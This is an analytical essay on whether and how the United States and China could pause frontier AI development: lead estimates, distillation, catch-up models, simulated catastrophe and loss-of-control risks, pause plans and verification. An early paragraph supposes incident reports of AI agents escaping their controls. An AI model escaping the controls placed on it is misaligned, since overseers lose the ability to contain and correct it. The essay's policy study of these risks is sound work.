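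By early December, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen, and the status of both arrangements was unclear, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by The Free Press Journal. Judging by what the two governments have made public, they have committed to talk and to set up a way of warning each other, but neither has agreed to slow any AI work, admit inspectors or change its position on chips.

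An incident channel is still a sensible place to start, because neither country has to stop building anything to use it. It could also change what each believes about the danger. Chinese officials who received a detailed account of how American AI agents escaped their controls might take recursive self-improvement more seriously than they would after reading Amodei's essay, and Americans could learn as much from a Chinese failure. But a report reveals a weakness, so each government may prefer to wait for the other to report first.

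Gong said in Hong Kong that the two sides should agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. The Hugging Face break-in would be a good test of any definition they choose, because nothing published so far shows whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about it.

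## If the United States slowed first: how long its lead would last

House Speaker Mike Johnson assumed that China would keep its speed if American companies stopped when he objected to a moratorium. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, reasoned the same way. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". If they are right, a six-month pause would erase a six-month lead.

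But some of China's speed comes from American work. Chinese companies distill American models, read American research and repeat methods that American companies have already proven. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would gradually have less to learn from them. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that some experts compare Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it. The comparison exaggerates their dependence, because a skier sinks when the boat stops, while Chinese companies also do their own research. How long an American lead would survive a pause depends on how much of China's progress comes from American work and how much from its own research.

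### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. ChinaTalk's December analysis starts from that figure and puts the present lag at six to seven months. It also gives a personal estimate that is two months longer, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

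Others find a smaller gap. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that leading Chinese models match closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Stanford's AI Index suggests that China has largely erased the American advantage in quality, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The index puts the gap on the Arena leaderboard at 2.7%, down from 17% in 2023, according to War on the Rocks. But if scores are rising slowly, even a 2.7% gap could take many months to close.

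Estimates of the lead also depend on the test used. Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian researcher cited in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on tests with published questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. He thinks Chinese companies may be tailoring their models to the published tests, possibly without meaning to. Six to seven months is therefore a reasonable middle estimate, but anything from four to ten has some support. The gap may be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that it could reach nine months as Washington restricts chip rentals abroad and American companies block distillation.

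All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. A government considering a pause needs to know how long China would take to reach today's American level, which scaling01 calls the forward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The two gaps are equal only if China keeps advancing at the same speed after the United States stops.

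### What China gains by following

ChinaTalk relies most on an estimate from the think tank IFP. As ChinaTalk describes the method, IFP starts with the compute advantage of the top American companies, which have about 16 times as much as the Chinese companies, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should put the United States about 13 months ahead. Using evidence such as distillation experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek, IFP then estimates that unauthorized distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch AI observes.

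80,000 Hours adds that distillation helps China as much as having four times as many chips would. These numbers are consistent if each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months, since a factor of 16 is four doublings and a factor of four is two. But if a doubling were worth only two months, compute alone would put China eight months behind, and distillation would have to make up only a month and a half of that gap.

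DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, Hindustan Times reports. So a weak model can learn a great deal from a strong one through distillation, but it is less clear that a model only months behind the frontier would gain as much. Chinese companies evidently think distillation is worthwhile, since Anthropic reported in September that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

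ChinaTalk estimates that the total gain from following is somewhat larger than IFP's figure, and that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without it. A company that waits a few months can often buy the same specialized training data for far less. It may also steal secrets or hear about a promising technique at a party. Sometimes just knowing that something can be done helps. Epoch AI cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months despite limited public information.

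Some writers think these estimates overstate the importance of distillation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that distillation gives a model a good start in learning to reason, but argues that it is far from the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing access to American models would not slow China substantially. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says that the campaigns Anthropic has reported had mixed effects, and that nobody knows how much other use the Chinese companies made of Anthropic's models. ChinaTalk rejects one rival explanation, that Chinese companies find more efficient methods, citing Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason why companies with less compute would discover better software faster than companies with more. Ho's argument seems right, but it doesn't show how much distillation contributes.

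If IFP's figures are right, the United States could stop for roughly 6.5 to 13 months before China caught up, assuming Chinese compute kept growing as before. The lower figure applies if following remained as useful to China as ever, and the higher one if it became useless at once. The answer would probably lie in between, because China could keep copying existing American models but would have less to learn from them as its own improved.

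### How long a halted leader stays ahead

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turns this reasoning into a formula. In the formula, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount of progress, *a*, each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share, *δ*, of the gap. If the gap is *G*, the follower advances by *a* + *δG* per month.

When the leader halts, the gap shrinks at that speed. Diffusion is strong at first and fades as the gap closes, until only the follower's own research remains. Mathematically, the quantity *G* + *a*/*δ* decays exponentially at rate *δ*. If the gap was *G*₀ when the leader stopped, it reaches zero after

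*T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *u* = *δG*₀/*a*.

Here *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. To compare the catch-up time *T* with the lag that people usually measure, Gan assumes that the follower was keeping pace before the halt. Its lag in months was then *G*₀/(*a* + *δG*₀), and dividing *T* by this gives

*T*/lag = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

This ratio is above 1 whenever there is any diffusion. Gan's main example has a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, so the ratio is 2. That requires *u* to be about 3.9, because 4.9 × ln 4.9 ÷ 3.9 is about 2. Diffusion therefore supplied 3.9/4.9 of the follower's progress before the halt, or about 80%, and *δ* is about 13% a month. The table uses these values and measures the gap in months of progress at the follower's old speed.

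| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Follower's speed compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

A follower that kept its old speed would have closed the gap by month six. In Gan's example, the follower still has nearly a third of the gap left at that point, and closing it takes another six months.

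Gan calculated the 80% from the lag and catch-up time in a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development; he didn't measure it. With the same 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lag would imply that diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lag would imply 58%. So the formula shows only how much diffusion someone must assume if they believe an American lead would last a year. If diffusion supplied half of China's progress, a six-month lead would last a little over eight months. If it supplied 30%, as a reader persuaded by Beren might think, the lead would last about seven months.

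### How slowly the leader can go

A leader that slows down without stopping can keep its lead forever if it still moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. If it moves more slowly, the follower eventually overtakes it, unless the leader reaches the end of the race first. In the example above, the minimum speed is about a fifth of the leader's former speed.

However, a leader that slows down can stay ahead and still have less time to react. If the leader in the example dropped to half speed, the follower would never pass it, but the gap would shrink until a later halt gave the leader less than seven months to react instead of 12.

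In Gan's fuller model, compute doubles every six months and AI speeds up AI research. The model covers a "takeoff" from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader uses half its compute for capability research, but it could keep its lead with only about 0.86%. The figure is this low because the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full-speed pace at the same capability, and because Gan assumes that progress grows with the square root of research compute, so cutting compute slows the leader by a smaller proportion. If the follower's own research ran at 42% of the leader's pace, the leader would need about 9%.

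### The simulated risk of catastrophe

Gan uses the fuller model to simulate the risk of a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. The risk is 80% if both countries race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety, and 27% if both pause for 12 months. The main advantage of a mutual pause is that it could continue after month 12, when a leader pausing alone would have to restart or let the follower overtake it.

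These percentages follow from scenario assumptions in a single-author preprint, and Gan himself calls the inputs illustrative. He starts from the AI Futures Project's judgment that an unrestrained takeoff carries a 75% risk. If the takeoff lasted 36 months instead of 18, the leader's pause would leave a 49% risk instead of 29%. The results depend even more on the assumption that the first country to finish also removes the danger from the other's AI, perhaps by some defensive intervention. If it doesn't, the risk is 99% if both race and 94% if the leader pauses. A leader that pauses alone would therefore gain very little unless it could protect itself from a less careful follower afterward.

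### Less compute, later releases or a full halt

The simulation is more useful for comparing kinds of slowdown under the same assumptions. In each row, the follower keeps racing.

| What the leader does | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Halts for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Halts for 12 months and gives all compute to customers | 71% | 96% |
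| Limits research to 5% of compute, with 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Keeps research at full speed, with 25% for safety | 57% | 99% |
| Slows whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Uses only older models to do AI research | 87% | 97% |

The last two rules would make the leader's AI safer if it had no rival. With a rival they are worse than racing, because they slow the leader late in the takeoff, when models are most dangerous. The follower then has equally powerful AI but less safety knowledge. The speed limit on recursive self-improvement that Amodei proposes could increase the danger in the same way if it applies only when AI is already doing most of the research and China isn't party to it. A steady limit on research compute spreads the delay more evenly and does much better in the simulation.

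ChinaTalk also argues that American companies could give up a large share of their compute without losing the lead, since each step up in capability requires multiplying compute. At IFP's exchange rate, giving up half would shorten the lead by about three months, and giving up three quarters would shorten it by 6.5 months, roughly all of it. These estimates don't count the help China would lose as American models improved more slowly.

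ChinaTalk separately considers delayed releases, in which American companies would keep building models but test each one for longer before releasing it. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese companies would go about six months without new models to distill, so the real American lead might stay the same or even widen. The delay would cost the American companies some revenue, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. But capabilities would keep growing inside the companies, as they would under the proposed minimum gap between releases.

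American companies can also reduce diffusion without slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect distillers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk points out that when a model writes software, its code and many of its actions remain visible even if its reasoning is hidden, and coding is where Chinese companies seem to have copied most. Coding is also the skill AI needs most to help build its successor. In Gan's fuller model, halving diffusion would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to nearly 15.

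### Using up a lead or dropping out

Carlsmith distinguishes using up a lead, where the leader stops but resumes development before the follower catches up, from dropping out of the race, where the leader never resumes.

Using up a lead is worthwhile only if the safety work is good. In Gan's simulation, a 12-month halt lowers the risk by 51 percentage points if the company uses the time for safety research, but by only 9 points if it just sells more of its existing product. Gan assumes that safety researchers learn a little more than twice as fast when they get all the compute that had gone to capabilities. This may be optimistic, since a company can reassign chips faster than it can double its number of good safety researchers. But if Amodei is right about today's models, the researchers would have plenty to study.

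A first step short of a pause is to raise safety's share of compute from 5% to 25% by diverting it from customers. In the simulation, this lowers the risk from 80% to 57% without slowing capability research, so the leader gives up revenue but none of its lead. A government worried about China could require this even if it was not yet willing to consider a pause.

A leader can't safely use up its whole lead. Gan's 12-month pause ends just as the follower catches up, which leaves no room for error. If the follower needed only nine months, the leader would restart in second place. Estimates of China's lag are uncertain, which is a good reason to end a pause well before the calculated limit.

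Dropping out reduces the risk less. In a country with several leading companies, one company's departure hardly changes the national lead. If the whole country drops out, the follower decides how carefully to continue. Gan's simulation includes a leader that comes close to dropping out, putting only 0.85% of its compute into research and 25% into safety. The risk is still 67%, and 64 points of that come from the follower's AI, so the leader has made its own work much safer without removing most of the danger.

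### Pausing now or later

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that an early unilateral pause uses up time that the leader will need later. A month of lead is probably worth more when models are close to being dangerous and researchers can study the systems they are worried about. A country that had used up its lead on weaker models would enter that period with a rival that had caught up.

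Under Gan's assumptions, a leader could rebuild much of its lead after a pause, which this argument doesn't account for. Suppose the leader in the 12-month example restarts at its old speed just as the follower catches up. The follower no longer has anything to copy, so it falls behind again. By the same formula, half the old gap returns in about five months and 80% in a year. Shulman's objection is therefore much weaker for a pause several years before AI becomes dangerous than for one a few months before. But a company may not win back lost customers so easily, and a government that has paused once for little visible benefit may find it hard to persuade voters to support another pause.

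In Gan's simulation, the best time for the leader to pause depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If it lasts 18 months, the leader does best to pause at the beginning, because what it learns about safety then protects it at every later stage. If it lasts 36 months, the leader does best to wait until about month 15. The simulation begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, so neither result supports a pause long before then. Gan also assumes that a month of safety research teaches as much with weak models as with strong ones. If stronger models teach more, as Amodei believes, the case for waiting is stronger.

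PauseAI responds to the worry about China by arguing that if the leader paused, followers would have less new work to copy. This is correct, but the effect takes time. Followers could still copy existing models and papers, and in the 12-month example the follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first half of the pause. Followers' reliance on imitation can therefore help justify a pause of several months, but it doesn't make an open-ended pause safe for the leader.

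### Would a follower without help work harder?

The formula assumes that the follower's own research doesn't change when the leader stops. It might well increase, since a company that can no longer advance by copying has more reason to experiment. If the follower doubled its own research on the day of the halt, the 12-month catch-up time would fall to about eight months. If the leader also halved diffusion, the follower would need about ten months, still less than the 12 it would need if neither diffusion nor its own research changed.

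Some Chinese executives already want to depend less on imitation. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling outside models, reportedly in part to avoid angering the White House. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, Zhang also said that distillation could at best keep closing the gap and would make overtaking difficult. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it became more original.

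But under Gan's square-root assumption, China would need four times the compute to double the speed of its research, and it would struggle to find that much. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and that American chips will provide about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of next year. China could move chips from serving customers to research, but its AI companies already earn little and would lose income.

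Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China's other strengths would not make up for its shortage of advanced chips. Abundant electricity can help China run less efficient chips but can't replace advanced ones. Chinese companies also struggle to attract Chinese researchers from American companies, which pay roughly eight times as much. China might not want to speed up its AI development, either. Brookings notes that Chinese policymakers and companies focus more on efficiency and on putting AI to use than on a single race to AGI. An American halt could change that by making overtaking look possible for the first time, but China would probably need longer than a pause of a few months to greatly expand its research.

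This makes a short American pause less dangerous than Johnson and Sacks suggest, but it may not persuade people who share their fears. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". If so, even a longer lead would not bring about a slowdown, because supporters of the race could always ask for a larger one.

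A trial pause would not settle the disagreement quickly either. After three months, the follower in Gan's example would be 3.5 months behind, compared with three if diffusion had no effect. Nobody could reliably detect that two-week difference, because companies release new models every few weeks at best and test results differ by several months. After six months, the difference would be nearly two months and easier to see. But by then the United States would have lost its lead if China had not slowed.

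## A verified US–China pause: how limiting a capability differs from limiting a stockpile

If China paused at the same time as the United States, the pause could last longer than the leading country could risk alone. Gan puts the risk of catastrophe at 7% with a 24-month joint pause spent on safety research, or 79% if the first country to finish can't end the danger from the other's AI. Before agreeing, each government would want to know that the other had stopped, and that it would learn of any cheating in time to respond.

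### Three plans for a joint pause

The strictest plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and start as the only members of its governing council. The coalition would find existing AI chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use and intelligence work, and gather them at declared sites. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (a common Nvidia chip) anywhere else. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

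The draft measures training by the total number of calculations used. It bans any run above 10²⁴, requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. Companies have already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit: training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as many calculations. People could keep using existing models. The halt would last until researchers had solved the main safety problems, potentially for decades, and the draft includes a plan for introducing it in stages.

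Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, starts more gently. As Gan summarizes it, the two governments agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and companies train models only in audited clusters. Both governments would tell chipmakers to supply only licensed customers and would help audit them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Axios' *First look* (2026) adds that the plan would spread power across more companies and countries. The plan still allows for large changes, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

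In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, describes how it would work. Chipmakers would first stop producing chips that can train new frontier models and switch to inference-only chips, which can only run approved models. Owners would retire their old chips as the new ones arrived. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that governments would meanwhile have to register the vast majority of existing chips and check that nobody was training with them.

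None of these plans requires one country to stop first. Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, told Nautilus that the United States could pause alone for a while and that this might interest China, but that the full ten-year pause would need both countries. His group assumes that each government wants to pause only if it can verify that the other is pausing.

The order of steps still matters to the follower. Plan A gives each side six years between the agreement and the pause to find out whether the other's declarations are honest, while neither has given up much. The hardwired pause is riskier in the middle, because the old chips stay in use until their replacements arrive. American companies have far more compute than Chinese ones, so China would probably want the largest stocks retired first, as it does with warheads.

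### Chips and models compared with warheads

All three plans borrow from nuclear arms control, where inspectors count objects and sometimes watch their destruction. AI differs in several ways.

| | Nuclear warheads | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Warheads, missiles and bombers | Chips, but also what the chips are doing |
| Proof of destruction | Inspectors can watch a warhead's dismantling | Inspectors can watch a chip's destruction, but can't be sure that no copy of a model survives |
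| Making another | Takes more bomb material and a new device | Takes a copy of a file, once the model exists |
| Better methods | Barely change how many warheads a limit allows | Let fewer chips train an equally capable model |
| Civilian value | None | Large |
| During a freeze | The number stays the same | Computing power can keep growing |
| A small hidden stock | Ready to use | Hidden chips need months of training, but a hidden model is ready to use |

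A warhead is dangerous in itself, while a chip is equipment that can make or run something dangerous. New START's inspectors could learn most of what they needed by visiting a base a few times a year. A visit to a data center shows only what its chips are doing that day, so Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous physical access.

The hardwired pause is meant to make counting chips useful again. If a chip can't practically train a new frontier model, inspectors can learn most of what matters by counting how many of each type a country has. A rudimentary chip of this kind already exists. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes a card from Taalas, a Toronto startup, with a single model built permanently into the silicon. Taalas says the card is very fast, but nobody had independently tested its speed when the article appeared. The model has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that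 a model learns in training), which is tiny by frontier standards, so the card isn't yet evidence that the method would work for a model like GPT-6 Astra.

A warhead treaty can work after the weapons exist, as the American and Russian cuts did. AI capabilities are much harder to undo. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once someone has trained a dangerous system, limits on training matter less and governments have to control who runs it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, rates the release of autonomous AI models as almost impossible to reverse. An AI limit therefore has to take effect before anyone has the capability it is meant to prevent.

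This makes the level of the pause important. *AI breakout time* argues that existing models speed up work on their successors, so the higher the limit, the less time a cheat needs to make the same further advance. Scher and colleagues set a low limit, which means giving up benefits. Plan A pauses when AI is already as good as the best human experts. Its inspectors would have had six years to practice by then, but a government that broke out of the pause would have that AI to help it.

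Better algorithms would make an AI pause harder to verify over time, a problem that warhead treaties never had. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* argues that governments can probably find and monitor every relevant data center as long as a cutting-edge model takes more than 100,000 chips to train. If the number needed halved every year, about 100 chips would be enough to train an equally capable model after ten years, and inspectors would have little hope of finding every cluster that size. If it halved only every three years, the number after ten years would be about 10,000. These rates are invented, but they show why, under the hardwired pause proposal, the pause's length depends on how fast training efficiency improves. In *Is a pause enforceable?*, which announces a paper, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten suggest that every such policy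 may have a breakdown point, where training runs become too small to police.

Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on better algorithms, as well as research that could defeat the monitoring. They would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce this. The research restrictions are the least attractive part of their plan, because research done in people's heads and on ordinary computers is hard to detect, and a ban would stop some work that had nothing to do with superintelligence. But without these restrictions, a chip limit would get weaker every year as algorithms improved.

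Letting data centers keep running existing models for civilian use makes a pause easier to accept, but it also leaves both countries with the equipment to resume development. Destroying the chips would make a breakout much slower, but it would eliminate most of what people value about AI.

How much a small hidden stock matters depends on what is in it. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. A government that hid 1.5% of Russia's usable warheads would have 66 bombs ready to fire. If the world had 10 million AI chips, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000, more than the roughly 100,000 that Fithian says trained GPT-6 Astra. But the missing chips would probably belong to many different owners, and Astra's training took four to six months. There would therefore be time to find a hidden cluster while it was training a model,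 whereas a hidden warhead could be fired immediately.

### Few factories and very large data centers

AI limits have one big advantage over most arms control because very few companies can make the chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and each machine ships in containers that fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes, Eichengreen and his co-authors write in Mint. ASML in turn depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. *Measured from the feed* (2026) reports that in 2025 four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and about 90% of its capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. Those companies used only about 12% of advanced processor production, so inspectors would learn more from watching the packaging and memory plants than every advanced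 chip factory.

*The Closing Window* describes tracking new production as "considerably easier" than finding chips that companies have already sold. But those chips are expensive, and Fithian points out that businesses report such purchases to the tax authorities to claim deductions. Big clusters are also easy to spot. He says the one in Texas that trained Astra is larger than Central Park.

Anthropic is less optimistic. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026), it wrote in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", that their inputs have many other uses, and that the incentive to defect quietly is enormous. Fithian argues that cheating would be hard to hide, comparing it to stealing the Louvre's entire Renaissance collection instead of the *Mona Lisa*. Anthropic has a point about what satellites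 can see, but Fithian is right that it would be hard to explain to an inspector on site why 100,000 chips were tied up for months.

The advantage may not last. China is trying to build the whole supply chain at home, though Fithian says it hasn't come close. *The Closing Window* warns that tracking would become much harder if production spread to more places, or if someone found a way to make AI chips without today's enormous factories. Both countries therefore have a reason to negotiate early, since neither can count on being able to check the other as easily in ten years.

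### What it costs to prove compliance

Verification for frontier AI could cover the size of a training run, the safety tests a company ran, or how people use a finished model, according to the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025). Checking any of these gives the inspecting country information, some of which the other country may prefer to keep secret.

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare because inspections thorough enough to show that each side is complying may also reveal where each is vulnerable. If no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough, two countries won't agree on a limit even if both would prefer it to an arms race.

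For AI, inspections would mostly expose knowledge. Large data centers are visible anyway, so declaring them gives away little. But inspectors have to understand research to tell whether it is forbidden, and they could take home what they learn. The leader has more to lose from this than the follower. In Gan's catch-up formula, doubling diffusion would cut the follower's catch-up time to about eight months in the 12-month example from the discussion of an American pause. If inspections taught China that much, the United States would have less time to respond to cheating.

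Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, accept this drawback. They propose that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to buildings, staff, messages, code and records of computing use. Companies already log most of this for themselves, so no one would have to invent anything. Inspectors could enforce detailed rules that counting chips could not, such as a ban on AI conducting AI research by itself. Choussat and Khoja add that governments can easily steal the companies' secrets anyway.

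I think they understate the loss. If stealing were that easy, Chinese companies would have had less reason to distill American models so extensively. But their main point is sound. Russian and American inspectors counted warheads inside each other's bases for decades without exotic technology, and trained people with full access to an AI company would be hard to fool on a large scale.

Others want devices that confirm what chips are doing without revealing anything else. Fithian says these tools are still in development and will probably take some time to become solid. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out standards that such checks would have to meet to slow training substantially, and its author knows of no prototype that meets them.

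Whether existing verification methods are good enough therefore depends largely on how much openness a government will tolerate. They probably are if each country lets the other's inspectors into its laboratories, but they aren't yet if each insists on keeping its research private. A government that says verification is impossible may only mean that it doesn't want to allow such inspections.

Trustworthy hardware could later make verification less burdensome. In *Part III*, a report on chips with a built-in processor that can verify what the chip has done, Aarne and Petrie (2025) ask how rivals could both trust such a device. The rivals could design it together and justify every choice to each other. If they can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could make its own security processor, and the chip would work only when the two processors agreed. Aarne and Petrie hope this duplication would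 raise the added cost only from about 5% to 10%. They think governments could introduce a basic version relatively quickly, but that very high assurance would take longer. Scher and colleagues sensibly suggest starting with human inspectors and moving to on-chip devices as engineers develop them, though the leader would be most exposed at the beginning.

### How much monitoring would keep both sides honest?

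Inspectors can miss some cheating as long as they catch enough of it, early enough, that cheating isn't worth the risk. Gan models a pause agreed between a leader and a follower as a game and works out how much monitoring this requires.

He gives each country a value of 1 for surviving and 4 for controlling what comes afterward, which the two share equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one secretly advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country's results are then:

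- both pause: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- it breaks out and the rival doesn't respond: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- both race: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- it waits while the rival breaks out: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Without monitoring, the pause is a prisoner's dilemma, because each country does better by racing whether its rival pauses (3.2 versus 2.5) or races (1.0 versus 0.6). With monitoring, a country that breaks the pause risks discovery. If it is caught, its rival resumes racing, since that is better than waiting, and the country that cheated gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

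Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would detect a breakout, and *w* the response window in months. The chance that the cheat escapes detection for the whole window is *e*^(−*mw*). Staying honest pays if 2.5 is at least as good as the gamble between 3.2 and 1.0, which works out as

*mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

The monitoring rate, *m*, must therefore be at least 0.383/*w* findings a month. A country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, and Gan assumes that monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27*m*. Neither will accept a reduction larger than its gain, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window, *w*, is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

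At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the frozen leader, so the condition holds easily. But Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause. Although the capability gap stays the same, a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and closes it faster.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Value of cooperating after paying for it |
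|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but monitoring would cost so much that both countries would prefer to race, which has a payoff of 1.0. A warhead freeze doesn't lose its value this way, because a two-year freeze doesn't shorten the time a country with 620 warheads would need to build another thousand.

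Deterring a rational government in this game takes little monitoring. At the start, a 32% chance of detecting a breakout within the window is enough. But a government that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time, and a president might reasonably want better odds than that. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the most that either country would accept, which is 0.0556. Even at that ceiling, a breakout on the first day would succeed about half the time.

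### What would make the agreement last longer

Gan varies the example in several ways.

| Change to the example | Catch-up time needed (months) | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | Never starts |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | Month 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 5.44 | Month 25.5 |
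| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | Month 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | 6.89 | Never starts |

Cheaper monitoring prolongs the agreement most. At half the cost, the agreement lasts almost to the end of the planned 36 months, by which time a cheat couldn't catch up before the scheduled restart. This is a strong argument for spending money on verification now, before anyone has agreed to a pause. A two-month delay in restarting shortens the agreement by eight months, so a leader that wanted a long pause would have to keep its staff and data centers ready to resume at once, even though that readiness would alarm the follower.

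Matched safety research makes the agreement more valuable. In Gan's simulation, the risk during cooperation falls by about a third if the follower does as much safety work as the leader. Applying that cut to the game reduces the risk from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and both countries are willing to pay for more monitoring.

Gan's catch-up time falls because compute grows. Under the hardwired pause, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models, so compute growth would no longer shorten the catch-up time, which might even lengthen as owners retired their old chips. Only better algorithms could still shorten it. Neither Plan A nor the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues ends chip production, and Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in Gan's main example.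 Under either plan, inspections would have to become much cheaper or much faster as the pause went on.

The estimate of month 18.9 deserves little confidence. Gan says he had no evidence to guide the values he put on survival and control, and he chose the monitoring cost too. Small changes to these inputs can produce a different game. If a government believed that its own breakout carried a risk above 34%, instead of 20%, breaking out would be worth less to it than cooperating. It would then be playing the stag hunt described earlier, and no one would need to monitor it to keep it cooperating.

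Gan also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader is decisive. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level first, in month 39.6. Cheating helps the follower only if it can do something valuable with its temporary lead, such as launch a crippling cyberattack. Gan also keeps the leader's own opportunity to cheat 12 months away throughout. If growing compute shortens that time too, the agreement may end at month 12.4.

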